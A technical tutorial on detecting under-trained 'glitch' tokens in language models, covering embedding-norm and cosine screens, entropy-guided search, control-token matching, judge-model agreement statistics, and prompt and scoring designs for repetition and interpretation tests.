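If the weights are available, a tester can look for signs of under-training in the embeddings before prompting the model. One of the two indicators Land and Bartolo use is the *norm*, or length, of a token's input embedding $e_i$. Weight decay can bring the norm of an unused token's embedding close to zero, so a small norm may mean the token was under-trained.

The other indicator uses the output embeddings, where training pushes all absent tokens in much the same direction. The tester picks some tokens that are certain to be unused, such as reserved entries or bytes that never occur in valid text, and averages their output embeddings to get a reference vector $u_{\text{ref}}$. The *cosine distance* of token $i$ from this reference is

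$$d_i = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert u_i \rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{ref}} \rVert}.$$

It is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles, so again small values are suspicious.

Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose two unused tokens have the output embeddings (3, 5) and (3, 3). Their average is $u_{\text{ref}}$ = (3, 4), which has length 5.

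| Token | Input embedding | Norm | Output embedding | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen fragment | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 | (4, 3) | 0.04 |
| Common word | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | (4, −3) | 1.00 |
| Start-of-text marker | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | (5, 12) | 0.03 |

For the fragment, the distance is 1 − (4×3 + 3×4)/(5×5) = 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Both indicators flag the fragment but not the common word, and they give different results for the start marker. Like Jamba's start marker, it appears constantly in the model's input, but the model never has to produce it, so only the marker's output embedding resembles those of unused tokens.

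Which indicator to use depends on the model's architecture and training. Land and Bartolo use the norm for models with separate input and output embeddings. The norm requires no reference tokens, and they expect it to be more sensitive. They use the cosine distance for models with tied embeddings, such as Gemma and Command R, because training then changes the embeddings of absent tokens too. The first version of OLMo also needed an output-based indicator, because its developers hadn't applied weight decay.

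The norm can mislead even when the input and output embeddings are separate. Ranking by norm would place the gambling tokens in gpt-oss among the least suspicious, whereas Miyashita's output-side score places them near the suspicious end. That score also flagged 植物百科通, a phrase about a plant encyclopedia that users had already reported as a glitch token. One known case is little evidence that the score works, but the two indicators rank the gambling tokens so differently that it is worth calculating both.

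### How many tokens the screen misses

An indicator only ranks tokens, so the tester still has to decide how many to test. Land and Bartolo checked what their 2% cut-off misses by running their repetition prompts, with the same 1% probability rule, on all eligible tokens of OLMo v1.7.

| Tokens tested | Number | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49,575 | 191 | 0.39% |
| Most suspicious 2% | 993 | 175 | 17.6% |

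The screen found 175/191 = 91.6% of the tokens that a full test confirms, and it avoided 48,582 of the 49,575 tests, or 98.0%. Since each test uses three prompts, the number of prompts falls from 148,725 to 2,979. The 16 tokens that the screen missed amount to about one in 3,000 of those it skipped. (Land and Bartolo's summary of all models gives 178 confirmed tokens for OLMo instead of 175. The number varies slightly with the indicator, and the output-based ones found between 177 and 179.)

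This result is strong for one model and one strict definition of failure, but a looser definition changes it considerably. The top 2% of Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary is 4,966 tokens, so even a perfect ranking would place only 29% of the 16,884 tokens that failed Tang and colleagues' repetition task in that top 2%.

If a large share of the candidates fail, the cut-off may be too strict. Land and Bartolo tested 2,966 tokens in Qwen1.5 32B, a model from 2024, and 2,450 failed. With a failure rate that high, many other tokens that would fail probably lie just beyond the cut-off. A tester can work down the ranking in batches until a batch's failure rate is close to that of a random sample.

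### Searching by the model's uncertainty

Later methods are designed to find tokens that a fixed indicator would miss. GlitchHunter, introduced in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, searches clusters of token embeddings because glitch tokens tend to cluster together. GlitchMiner, whose final version Wu and colleagues published in 2026, searches for tokens that make the model uncertain.

GlitchMiner puts a token $t$ into a repetition prompt and begins the model's answer for it, so that the token should come next. It then measures the *entropy* of the model's next-token probabilities:

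$$H(t) = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v)\,\ln p(v).$$

If the model gives one token a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02, the entropy is about 0.10. If it gives four tokens 0.25 each, the entropy is 1.39. Calculating this for every token would take as many model calls as testing the whole vocabulary, so GlitchMiner uses a local search:

1. Start from one token $c$, by default the one with the smallest embedding norm, and calculate its entropy and the gradient, which shows how the entropy changes as the embedding changes.
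2. Find the 32 untested tokens with the nearest embeddings and estimate the entropy of each as $\hat H(t) = H(c) + \nabla H(c) \cdot (e_t - e_c)$.
3. Test the eight with the highest estimates, and record a token as a glitch token only if it fails under three different prompts.
4. Continue from whichever of the eight has the highest actual entropy.

The search stays among near neighbours because the estimate in step 2 becomes unreliable for tokens with very different embeddings.

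Wu and colleagues compared the three methods on ten models from 2023 and 2024. With 2,000 tokens tested per model, GlitchMiner found 980 glitch tokens on average, Land and Bartolo's screen 886, and GlitchHunter 83. GlitchMiner's largest lead over the screen was on Llama 2 7B, with 532 tokens against 186. But the simpler screen sometimes found more, with 664 tokens against 568 in the first 1,000 tests on Llama 3.1 8B, and 1,893 against 1,839 in 2,000 tests on Qwen2.5 7B. Wu and colleagues describe the screen as using only the norm. If they applied the norm to the two Gemma models, where Land and Bartolo would use the cosine distance, the comparison may be unfair to the screen on those models.

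Entropy is also just as low when a model gives a probability of 0.98 to a wrong token as when it gives 0.98 to the right one. GlitchMiner could therefore miss a token that the model always copies as the same wrong word. The search also needs gradients, which closed models don't provide. For most testers with an open-weight model, the embedding screen is the better starting point because it is much simpler and finds nearly as many tokens on average.

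### Matching the control tokens

Suppose a model copies 73% of the candidate tokens and 93% of the control tokens. Some of the 20-point gap may come from differences between the groups other than under-training.

Imagine that the model copies 95% of well-trained whole words but only 75% of well-trained fragments, and that under-training lowers both rates by 10 points. If 60% of the candidates are fragments, the model copies 0.4×85 + 0.6×65 = 73% of them. If only 10% of the controls are fragments, it copies 0.9×95 + 0.1×75 = 93% of those. Controls with the same share of fragments as the candidates would score 0.4×95 + 0.6×75 = 83%, and the gap would be 10 points. The poor match has doubled the apparent effect. In general,

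$$\text{observed gap} = \text{true effect} + (f_T - f_C)\,d,$$

where $f_T$ and $f_C$ are the shares of fragments among the test and control tokens, and $d$ is the extra difficulty of a fragment. Here that is 10 + 0.5×20 = 20 points.

Real tokens differ in the same way. Qwen3.8-27B fails on "rastructure" and passes on "Infrastructure", but "rastructure" is a fragment and "Infrastructure" is a whole word, so we can't tell from this pair whether under-training caused the different results. A better control for "rastructure" would be another fragment of about eleven letters that is common in the training text.

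Length matters because an exact match requires every character to be right. If a model copies each character correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it copies a two-character token correctly 98% of the time but an eight-character token only 92% of the time. Script matters too. Land and Bartolo observed that a model with a strong bias towards English may translate a foreign token instead of copying it, so a Chinese token needs a Chinese control. They also noticed that models often drop a leading space after a quotation mark, even with normal tokens, so a token with a leading space needs a control that has one.

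Topic matters most in the interpretation task, where a model may fail because it doesn't know the subject. The controls for a betting site's name should be names of similarly obscure businesses, not everyday phrases. Good matches may not exist, since almost all the long gambling phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary are spam. In that case, a tester can give the same phrases to a model whose tokenizer splits them into smaller tokens, as Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-4-turbo.

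For each candidate, the tester can list the tokens that match it in script, length, whether they start with a space, and whether they are a word or a fragment, then remove any that are also candidates and pick a control at random from the rest. Matching by topic and telling words from fragments may require a person who reads the language. If a candidate has no match, the tester should leave it out of the comparison and report how many were left out.

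Using only tokens that have already passed the test as controls biases the comparison. Tang and colleagues label a token "normal" if it passes all three of their tasks. This is sensible for studying repairs, but controls chosen this way would score 100% on the same repetition prompt by design. A random sample of Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary would score about 93%, so selecting controls this way would by itself add about 7 points to the gap between the controls and the tokens being tested.

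The other mistake is to match on the property under study. If the question is whether rarity in training causes failures, controls that are equally rare will hide the effect. Controls can still be matched on token ID, which roughly reflects how common a token was in the text used to build the tokenizer. If two otherwise similar tokens have nearby IDs and only one fails, a difference in the model's training becomes a more likely explanation.

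### Checking that the right tokens reached the model

A comparison can't be trusted if the code mixes up the groups of tokens, even if the groups were well chosen. A LessWrong forum post tested the hypothesis that glitch tokens do more harm in complex tasks than in simple ones. In the complex task, GPT-2 small (the smallest version of GPT-2) had to follow a written instruction to repeat a string. It succeeded with 34% of ordinary tokens and 16% of glitch tokens. In the simple task, the model saw a random sequence of tokens several times and had to continue the pattern. It scored 91% with ordinary tokens and 90% with what the author believed were glitch tokens. These results seemed to support the hypothesis.

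The author later found that the code for the simple task had used ordinary tokens in both groups. After rerunning the experiments, the author withdrew the claim, writing that there was no longer any strong reason to believe it.

The scores couldn't have revealed the mistake. With 1,000 trials in each group, the standard error of the difference between 91% and 90% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.91 \times 0.09}{1000} + \frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{1000}} \approx 0.013,$$

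or 1.3 points. A gap of one point is just what two samples of ordinary tokens would produce, but it is also what the author expected if glitch tokens did no harm in the simple task. A partial mix-up is even harder to notice. If a share $c$ of the test group consists of ordinary tokens, the expected gap shrinks to $(1-c)$ times its true size. With half the tokens wrong, an 18-point gap would become 9, which still looks like a reasonable result.

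A reliable check therefore has to examine the inputs. The tester saves the token IDs of every prompt exactly as the model receives them, extracts the IDs at the positions where the test tokens should be, and calculates

$$r = \frac{\text{extracted IDs that are on the candidate list}}{\text{all extracted IDs}}.$$

In the test group $r$ should be 1, and in the control group it should be 0. In the forum author's experiment, the simple task would have given a value close to 0 in both groups. Even if the code had drawn tokens at random from GPT-2's whole vocabulary, only about 0.3% of them would have been on the list, because about 133 of the 50,257 entries are the "truly weird" tokens the author meant to test. Looking at ten prompts would have been enough to find the error.

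With a closed model, the tester can run the saved prompts through the public tokenizer instead, although this can't reveal changes the provider makes to the prompt afterwards. The check also catches a candidate that has lost its leading space and so split into ordinary tokens. The candidate list should come from a file saved before the experiment, not from the variable the test code uses, because a swap in that variable would affect both the prompts and the check.

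## The interpretation task: asking what a token means and marking the answer

In the interpretation task, the tester has to decide what counts as a right answer before marking anything, whereas in the repetition task the right answer is the token itself. The question format also matters, because some formats let a model score well on a token it can't read.

### Question formats

*CIBuzzBench* (2026), a test of Chinese internet slang, lists several formats from earlier research: explaining a phrase, identifying its origin, writing an example, and choosing the phrase that suits a context. Zhang and colleagues used open explanation, which gives the model only the token to work from. A wrong explanation also shows what kind of mistake the model made. But the answers vary in length and detail, so marking them takes judgement.

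Translation produces shorter answers that are easier to mark, and it is a good test of whether the model read the token at all. But a correct translation is weak evidence that the model knows how people use the token. For example, Zhang and colleagues list 太阳城, literally "Sun City", as a gambling token in Llama 3's vocabulary. A model that reads the three characters can translate them without knowing that the phrase names a casino.

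Multiple choice is the easiest format to mark, but it reveals the most about the answer. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 new Chinese expressions, including 850 old words with a new meaning. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 defined 54.9% of these 850 correctly, but scored 96.5% when it had to pick which of four sentences used the word in its new sense. Blind guessing explains little of the difference. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores $k + (1-k)/4$, so it would have to know 95% of the answers to score 96.5%.

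The options probably explain much of the rest. One item uses 养鱼, literally "fish farming", which is also slang for keeping several romantic prospects at once. Three of the sentences are about raising fish and the fourth is about flirting, so a model can pick the odd one out without having met the slang. To measure how much such clues can help, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to choose answers without seeing the questions. It got 41% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with ten options per question, where guessing gives 10%. A model without this training may not use the clues as well. A tester can check how much the clues help by running the same items with a blank in place of the token.

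Asking for an example sentence requires the model to write the token, so it may fail because it can't produce the token, even if it understands it. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap between explaining and producing when they asked models to restore the original form of respelled phrases. Kimi-K2.5, the strongest model they tested, correctly explained 石乐志 as a pun on 失了智, "lost one's wits", but when asked for the original phrase, it wrote 失智, "dementia". It failed to restore 27.9% of the Chinese sound-alike phrases that it had defined correctly. A model can also pass without understanding the token by writing a sentence like "I saw this phrase online yesterday", which would suit almost any token.

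For most purposes, the best main test is to ask the model for an open-ended explanation of the token. A second question can ask for a translation, to distinguish reading the characters from knowing the phrase.

### Context, language and wording

Putting the token in a sentence makes the question more natural, but the sentence can also supply the answer. Zhao and colleagues took 1,058 expressions that GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 had all failed to define, and asked again with example sentences. Each model defined between 37% and 50% of them when given one sentence, and between 53% and 67% when given three. They conclude that the models already had the knowledge and needed context to activate it. However, the prompt told the models to infer the meaning from the examples, so a model could have worked out an expression it had never seen. In a token test, "he lost his savings on" followed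 by an unreadable token would already suggest gambling. Asking about the token alone first is safer, with context tested as a separate condition that has its own blank-token control.

Context can also change which token the model receives, because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words. GPT-4o's vocabulary contains both 天天中彩票 and the longer 天天中彩票能, so if 能 follows the first, the tokenizer may produce the longer token. Putting quotation marks around the phrase should prevent this, and the saved token IDs will show whether it worked.

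The instructions also give the model context. Zhao and colleagues told the model that the term was a new expression or internet slang, which is a hint not to rely on the literal meaning. Zhang and colleagues gave no such hint, so their question was harder for a phrase like 北京赛车, the lottery game whose name literally means "Beijing racing car". Neither choice is wrong, but the scores aren't comparable because the instructions differed.

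Both teams wrote their questions in Chinese. An English question about a Chinese phrase adds translation to the task. The model may know the phrase but not a good English equivalent, or may translate it when the tester wanted an explanation. A tester who doesn't read Chinese can still keep translation separate by asking in Chinese and having the answers translated, although the translation can introduce errors.

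Zhang and colleagues used a single wording, so their test can't show whether a failure comes from the token or from the way they asked. Using several wordings can help separate the two, but the tester then needs a rule for combining the results. Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time under each of three wordings, independently. It passes all three 51% of the time, at least two 90% of the time, and at least one 99% of the time. Answers to similar questions aren't independent in practice, so the range would be narrower, but the rule can still change the score a lot. Testers should choose the rule in advance and report the score for each wording.

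### Deciding what the right answer is

A *reference answer* is a short description of what the tester will accept as correct. For 在线观看, the literal meaning, "watch online", is enough. The answer for 北京赛车 needs more care because its literal meaning is misleading. A fragment such as "ertain" has no meaning of its own.

To find out how people use a phrase, the tester can search for it and go by what most of the top five results are about, as Zhang and colleagues did in their labelling. The tester should record the date and the search engine, because a search for 菲律宾申博 leads to a betting site on Google but to doctoral applications on mainstream Chinese services. Two careful testers could therefore write different reference answers.

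A label from a study of polluted tokens can be wrong, so it can't replace checking what the token means. In their list for GLM-4, a Chinese model, Zhang and colleagues include 锅内倒入 and translate it as a meaningless fragment. It means "pour into the pan", and people who read Chinese recipes could explain it.

The reference answer must also specify which details are required and which are optional. Zhao and colleagues asked native speakers to define a sample of their expressions, and a judge model marked the definitions against the reference answers. The speakers scored 85.6% overall but only 80% on foreign borrowings. Some correctly explained 哈基米 as "cat" but lost the mark for not mentioning its Japanese origin. If the question asks only for the meaning, the origin should be optional.

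The table gives possible rules for five kinds of token.

| Kind of token | Example | A correct answer must say | Also acceptable | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain phrase | 在线观看 | watching something online | "streaming" | an unrelated activity |
| Phrase with another meaning in use | 北京赛车 | a lottery game | the lottery and the literal meaning | only a motor race |
| Ambiguous name | 菲律宾申博 | a betting site | both readings | only doctoral applications |
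| Fragment | "ertain" | part of a longer word | the meaning of "certain", if the answer names that word | an invented definition |
| Name from program code | "$PostalCodesNL" | a variable name for postal codes | a guess that NL means the Netherlands | a person or a product |

The results should have a separate code for answers that give only the literal meaning, or only the other reading of an ambiguous name. These answers are wrong under these rules, but the model must have identified the characters to produce them. Fragments also need a separate score because they test whether the model can recognize how a token fits into words.

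### What a wrong answer can look like

Under a simple right-or-wrong rule, "I don't know" gets the same mark as an invented definition, though users are more likely to act on the invention. The type of answer also helps diagnose the failure, since a model that refuses to discuss 北京赛车 because it concerns gambling has evidently recognized the token and its meaning.

A model may also explain a different phrase accurately and fluently, and a marker who doesn't check the answer against the token may accept it. Vague answers are another problem, because "a phrase used on websites" would be true of most of the polluted Chinese tokens. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, gave its judge a separate "cannot answer" label to distinguish some of these outcomes.

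The following six answers to "What does 北京赛车 mean?" and the two raters' marks are invented. The reference answer is "a lottery game". The strict rule requires an answer to identify a lottery and contain no errors, while the lenient rule requires only that it identify gambling. A 1 means the rater accepted the answer.

| Invented answer | Outcome | Strict: rater A | Strict: rater B | Lenient: rater A | Lenient: rater B |
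|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "A lottery game with a car-racing theme." | correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. "Something to do with gambling." | vague | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. "I can't help with gambling." | refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. "I don't know this phrase." | honest "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. "A carmaker based in Beijing." | different phrase (北京汽车) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. "A proverb about being patient." | confident invention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

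Under the strict rule, both raters mark one of the six answers correct, an accuracy of 16.7%. Under the lenient rule, rater A marks two correct (33.3%) and rater B marks three (50%). They disagree about the refusal because the rule leaves unclear whether a refusal can count as identifying gambling.

The raters agree on five of the six answers under the lenient rule, but two people marking at random would also agree on some. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

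$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater accepts an answer. Here $p_o$ = 5/6. Rater A accepts 1/3 of the answers and rater B accepts 1/2, so

$$p_e = \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12, \qquad \kappa = \frac{5/6 - 1/2}{1 - 1/2} \approx 0.67.$$

Under the strict rule the raters agree on every answer, so kappa is 1. If rater B had also rejected the first answer, B would have rejected all six, and the raters would still agree on five of them, or 83%. But chance agreement would also be 5/6, so kappa would be 0. Raw agreement can therefore look high when most answers get the same mark, which is likely in a test of tokens that a model handles badly.

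Six answers are far too few for a useful kappa. Its approximate standard error is $\sqrt{p_o(1-p_o)/\left(n(1-p_e)^2\right)}$, which is 0.30 here. With 200 answers and the same $p_o$ and $p_e$, the standard error would be about 0.05, and a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.56 to 0.77.

### Human raters and judge models

Human raters who read the language and know the phrases provide the standard for checking the other methods, but they are slow and don't always agree. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content* (2025), two people compared the definitions that different methods produced for 100 Chinese buzzwords. They agreed on which definition was more accurate in 71.5% of cases, and on which was more complete in only 61.9%. Marking answers right or wrong against a clear reference should be easier than ranking two definitions. *Judge's Verdict*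 (2025), which compared 54 judge models with human raters, reports an average kappa of 0.80 between the humans on 1,994 items. Half of the judge models did about as well as the humans or better.

A judge model with a reference answer only has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Judge models do this very well for short factual answers. *Why Don't You Know?* had a person mark 50 answers from each model for each type of question, and the judge agreed with the person on 98% to 100% of them, depending on the type.

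Explaining slang is closer to the interpretation task. Zhao and colleagues used a large Qwen3 model as the judge and gave it the expression, the reference and the tested model's definition. The judge had to accept a definition if the core meaning was right, even if it was simplified, and reject it if any part was clearly wrong. Three people marked 1,000 of the same definitions, and the judge agreed with the majority on 95%, with a kappa of 0.74. It accepted a few empty answers, against its instructions. For the final scores, Zhao and colleagues marked empty answers as wrong whatever the judge had decided, which any tester can do with a short program.

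Raw agreement of 95% and a kappa of 0.74 imply chance agreement of (0.95 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.81, so nearly nine in ten of the sampled definitions must have received the same mark. The 18 models averaged about 33% correct in the main results, which would give a more even split. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Without a reference answer, the judge has to supply the correct answer itself. Chandak and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, the judge that Zhang and colleagues used, by comparing its marks on hard mathematics problems with those of a rule-based program. Agreement, measured by Scott's pi, which is similar to kappa, was 0.98 when DeepSeek-V3 had the reference answer and 0.72 when it didn't. Mathematics is very different from Chinese gambling phrases, but judges also did worse without references on science and general-knowledge questions. In those cases, more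 than 80% of the mistakes made by DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini were wrong answers marked as correct.

A newer judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to mark a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies. The judge saw the documents the chatbot had retrieved and three marked examples. Its correctness scores averaged 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.24 from the human raters, and kappa was only 0.14. Kappa was higher, at 0.40, for whether the documents supported the answers, which the judge could check directly.

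*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges given reference answers tend to mark down correct answers that the references omit. If the reference for 菲律宾申博 mentions only the betting site, an answer that correctly gives both readings may be marked wrong. The tester can reduce this risk by including the "also acceptable" answers in the judge's instructions.

The marking rule also affects agreement. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), people and judge models rated 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the human marks on 83.9% of answers when correct and incomplete ones both counted, but on only 68.7% when only correct ones counted. Partial answers are evidently hard to mark consistently, and explanations of obscure phrases are often partial.

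### What judge errors do to a comparison

Zhang and colleagues gave their judge no reference answer and don't report checking its marks against those of human markers. Their instruction to the judge also doesn't say whether an explanation has to match a token's literal meaning or its meaning in use. A judge following it could accept either a motor race or a lottery as the meaning of 北京赛车.

To see how such errors might affect the results, let $t$ be the true share of correct explanations, $s$ the share of correct ones that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The reported accuracy is then

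$$a = s\,t + f\,(1 - t).$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for normal and polluted tokens, the reported gap between the groups is $(s - f)$ times the true gap. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, provides realistic values for $s$ and $f$. Its judge accepted 85% of the answers that human raters had accepted and 3.2% of those they had rejected. The judge often rejected answers that were right but short on detail, and it accepted 62.1% of answers overall, compared with 72.0% for the humans. If $s$ and $f$ had these values in both groups, GPT-4o's reported loss of 44.3 points on interpretation would correspond to a true loss of about 54 points (44.3/0.818).

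Errors that affect both groups equally can therefore only shrink the gap. The judge could inflate it only by marking explanations of polluted tokens more harshly than explanations of normal ones. It may have done so to some extent, but it accepted far more of GPT-4-turbo's explanations of polluted phrases than of GPT-4o's. Harsher marking of those phrases should have affected both models, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

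Any new study needs to check the assumption of equal error rates, because a judge that does well on ordinary items may do badly on strange ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 with human markers when checking medical concepts, but only 0.24 on concepts that had been altered. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), judge models are also generally weaker than people at understanding cultural common sense and ambiguity, both of which matter for spam slogans.

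### Checking that the judge can read the token

A judge that misreads a token may compare the explanation with the wrong phrase. If the judge shares the tested model's vocabulary, both could misread the token in the same way, and the judge might accept a wrong explanation. The tester can first run each phrase through the judge's tokenizer to see whether the phrase becomes a single token. In DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary, Zhang and colleagues' detector found only 17 polluted tokens, none of them about gambling.

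A judge with a different vocabulary may still misread the phrases, so the tester should also give it the repetition task. If it can't copy a phrase, its marks for that phrase are suspect. Even if it can, it may not know what the phrase means. If the judge marks without a reference answer, the tester can check this by submitting two explanations for each token. One is the tester's own reference answer, which the judge should accept, and the other is the reference answer for a different token, which it should reject. The two tokens should share a topic, because telling a lottery from a betting site is a better test than telling a lottery from a streaming site.

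A judge with a reference needs a different check, because it may ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and found that judges often still relied on their prior knowledge to mark answers. A judge that associates 菲律宾申博 with doctoral applications might accept that explanation even when the reference describes a betting site. To test for this, the tester can supply a false reference and an answer that matches it, which the judge should accept.

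If the judge can't read a token but the reference answer is good, the tester can leave the token out and ask the judge only whether the model's answer and the reference answer mean the same thing. *Climate Finance Bench* tried something similar by hiding the question from its judge, the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Under the rule that counted only correct answers, the judge's agreement with the human marks fell from 179 to 165 of the 330 answers. Showing a judge a token it misreads could easily reduce agreement by more than that.

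Whichever judge the tester uses, people should also mark a sample of the real answers. The sample should include enough answers about both test and control tokens to estimate $s$ and $f$ for each group. The markers shouldn't see the judge's marks or know which group a token belongs to, since a marker who expects the polluted tokens to fail may mark vague answers about them more harshly.

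## The repetition task: asking for an exact copy and scoring it

A short program can score the answers in the repetition task, but the results can depend heavily on details such as whether the prompt puts quotation marks around the token and whether a dropped space counts as an error. Different choices have produced counts of 20 and 6,425 bad tokens for versions of the same model.

### What copying a token requires

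To copy a token, a model must first identify it from its input embedding, which has to be distinctive enough for this. The model's layers must then pass the token's identity from its position in the prompt to the position where the answer begins. There, the token's output embedding must give it a higher score than every other token in the vocabulary.

The model can also write the same text with smaller tokens. In the toy vocabulary built from "tree", "three", "red" and "the", it could answer with the single token "three" or with "th" followed by "ree", and the user would see no difference. To return the single token, the model only has to identify which token it was given, so it can succeed without having learned how the token is spelled. Writing "th" and "ree" requires the spelling but not a good output embedding for "three".

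### Prompt designs

The simplest prompt just asks the model to repeat the token. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked "Can you repeat the token '{token}' and return it back to me?", a format they chose to limit the influence of context. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) used an equally plain request in GlitchQuiz, a set of detection tests. In the version they used for *GlitchPatch*, the prompt is "Repeat the string:" followed by the token, without quotation marks.

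garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses, uses six polite wordings of the same request, so its result doesn't depend on a single phrasing. However, it takes its tokens from a fixed list that consists mostly of the GPT-2 tokens made famous in 2023, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". A model with a newer vocabulary reads most of these strings as several ordinary tokens, so a pass says almost nothing about the model's own vocabulary. The list even contains 天, one of the most common characters in Chinese.

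If the prompt only asks for a copy, the model may explain the token, correct it, or add a friendly remark. Worked examples make this less likely. The GlitchHunter test, described in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, begins with correct copies of "Hello", "215" and a string of punctuation marks. Such examples are especially useful for tokens without letters, where the model may otherwise fail to identify the text to copy.

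The same prompt also begins the model's answer with "Of course! Here is the repeated string", which makes a refusal or a long preamble less likely. But the model may then repeat this opening instead of the token, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with "BundleOrNil". In the seven models the study tested, all from 2022 or 2023, between 16% and 28% of the failed copies repeated part of the prompt or asked what the user meant.

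Land and Bartolo used three prompts that work even for *base models*, which have had no training in following instructions. One describes a device that repeats its input exactly and shows it repeating the tested token about 20 times. Another contains the same token many times in a row. The third asks what the token means, after an example in which the assistant starts its reply by quoting the phrase it was asked about. This prompt resembles the interpretation task, but Land and Bartolo check only whether the model is about to write the token and ignore any explanation.

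For closed models, Land and Bartolo put the tokens in a list of "passwords" in Python code and asked the model to print each one unchanged on its own line. People expect passwords to look strange, so the model should be less likely to correct them. They also put a short label in front of some tokens so that a leading space didn't directly follow a quotation mark.

| Design | What it guards against | What can still go wrong |
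|---|---|---|
| Bare request | examples that make copying too easy | the model explains, corrects or comments |
| Worked examples | misunderstanding the task | the model copies an example instead |
| Quotation marks | doubt about where the token begins and ends | the marks merge with the token, or the model drops a leading space |
| Answer already begun | refusals and preambles | the model repeats the opening |
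| Password list | tidying of strange strings | a mistake on one token may affect the next |

Quotation marks cause the most trouble with tokens that contain punctuation. If the token is `">`, the tokenizer may merge its quotation mark with the one placed before it, so the model never receives the token under test. Saving the token IDs of each prompt will show when this happens. Varying the marks also helps, which is why Land and Bartolo use « » in one prompt and ordinary quotation marks in another.

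### Marking the text

To score an exact match, the tester has to decide whether to compare characters or the bytes that encode them. Both methods give the same result for complete characters, but they can differ for tokens that contain only part of a character. For example, the first two bytes of 天 and the first two bytes of 彩 are different, but most software displays both as the same replacement symbol, �. A program that compares the displayed text would accept one as a copy of the other, whereas a byte comparison would reject it.

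A byte comparison can also reject a copy that looks perfect. The é in "réalis", a token that Vicuna-13B failed on in 2023, can be a single two-byte character or an ordinary e followed by a combining accent, three bytes in all. The tester can convert the token and the answer to the same form before comparing them, which is called *Unicode normalization*. This is usually fairer, because a model that returns the other form has clearly read the token.

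Leading spaces are harder to score. A strict rule counts a missing space as a failure, but models also drop spaces from ordinary tokens, and few users would notice. The best solution is to give dropped spaces a separate label and report the score with and without counting them as failures.

Some answers contain a correct copy along with quotation marks, a full stop or a remark. Zhang and colleagues used a worked example to discourage such additions in their study of Chinese spam phrases. A tester who gives no example has to remove the additions afterwards or accept any answer that contains the token. The second method can pass wrong answers. If the token is "ring" and the model answers only "Here is the repeated string:", the answer passes because "string" contains "ring". An answer with ten copies also passes when the prompt asked for one.

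The following seven answers to a request to repeat "wurden" (German for "were" or "became") show how much the scoring rule can matter. Llama 2 13B Chat returned "werden", and the other six answers are invented. The "cleaned" rule removes outer quotation marks, a final full stop, and a standard opening phrase before comparing.

| Answer | Strict | Cleaned | Contains the token | Code to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
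| wurden | pass | pass | pass | exact copy |
| "wurden" | pass only without the marks | pass | pass | added quotation marks |
| Of course! Here is the string: wurden. | fail | pass | pass | added commentary |
| wurden wurden wurden | fail | fail | pass | too many copies |
| werden | fail | fail | fail | near miss |
| Garten | fail | fail | fail | unrelated word |
| I can't repeat that. | fail | fail | fail | refusal |

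Only one of the seven answers passes under the strict rule. The answer in the second row fails because the model included quotation marks in it. Three answers pass after cleaning, and four pass under the containment rule.

A limit on answer length can also cause failures. Tang and colleagues allow 64 tokens and turn off the reasoning mode of the Qwen models, which could otherwise use all 64 before the answer begins. This limit is plenty for a copy, but a test that asks for the token letter by letter needs a higher one, because a 33-letter token with hyphens between its letters can take 65 tokens. Answers about glitch tokens also tend to be long. Without a limit, they averaged 199 tokens in the GlitchHunter study, compared with 59 for normal tokens. Testers should mark answers that reached the limit and keep the raw text of every answer so they can apply a different scoring rule without rerunning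 the test.

The tester shouldn't ask the model to check its own copy. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI models older than GPT-4o returned wrong strings and then couldn't tell them apart from the originals.

### Near misses and fragments

Llama 2's answer to "wurden" was "werden", the infinitive of the same verb, so the model had evidently picked up some information about the token. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer to " davidjl" was "justice", which has no apparent connection to the token. Exact match scores both answers as failures, but they suggest different problems.

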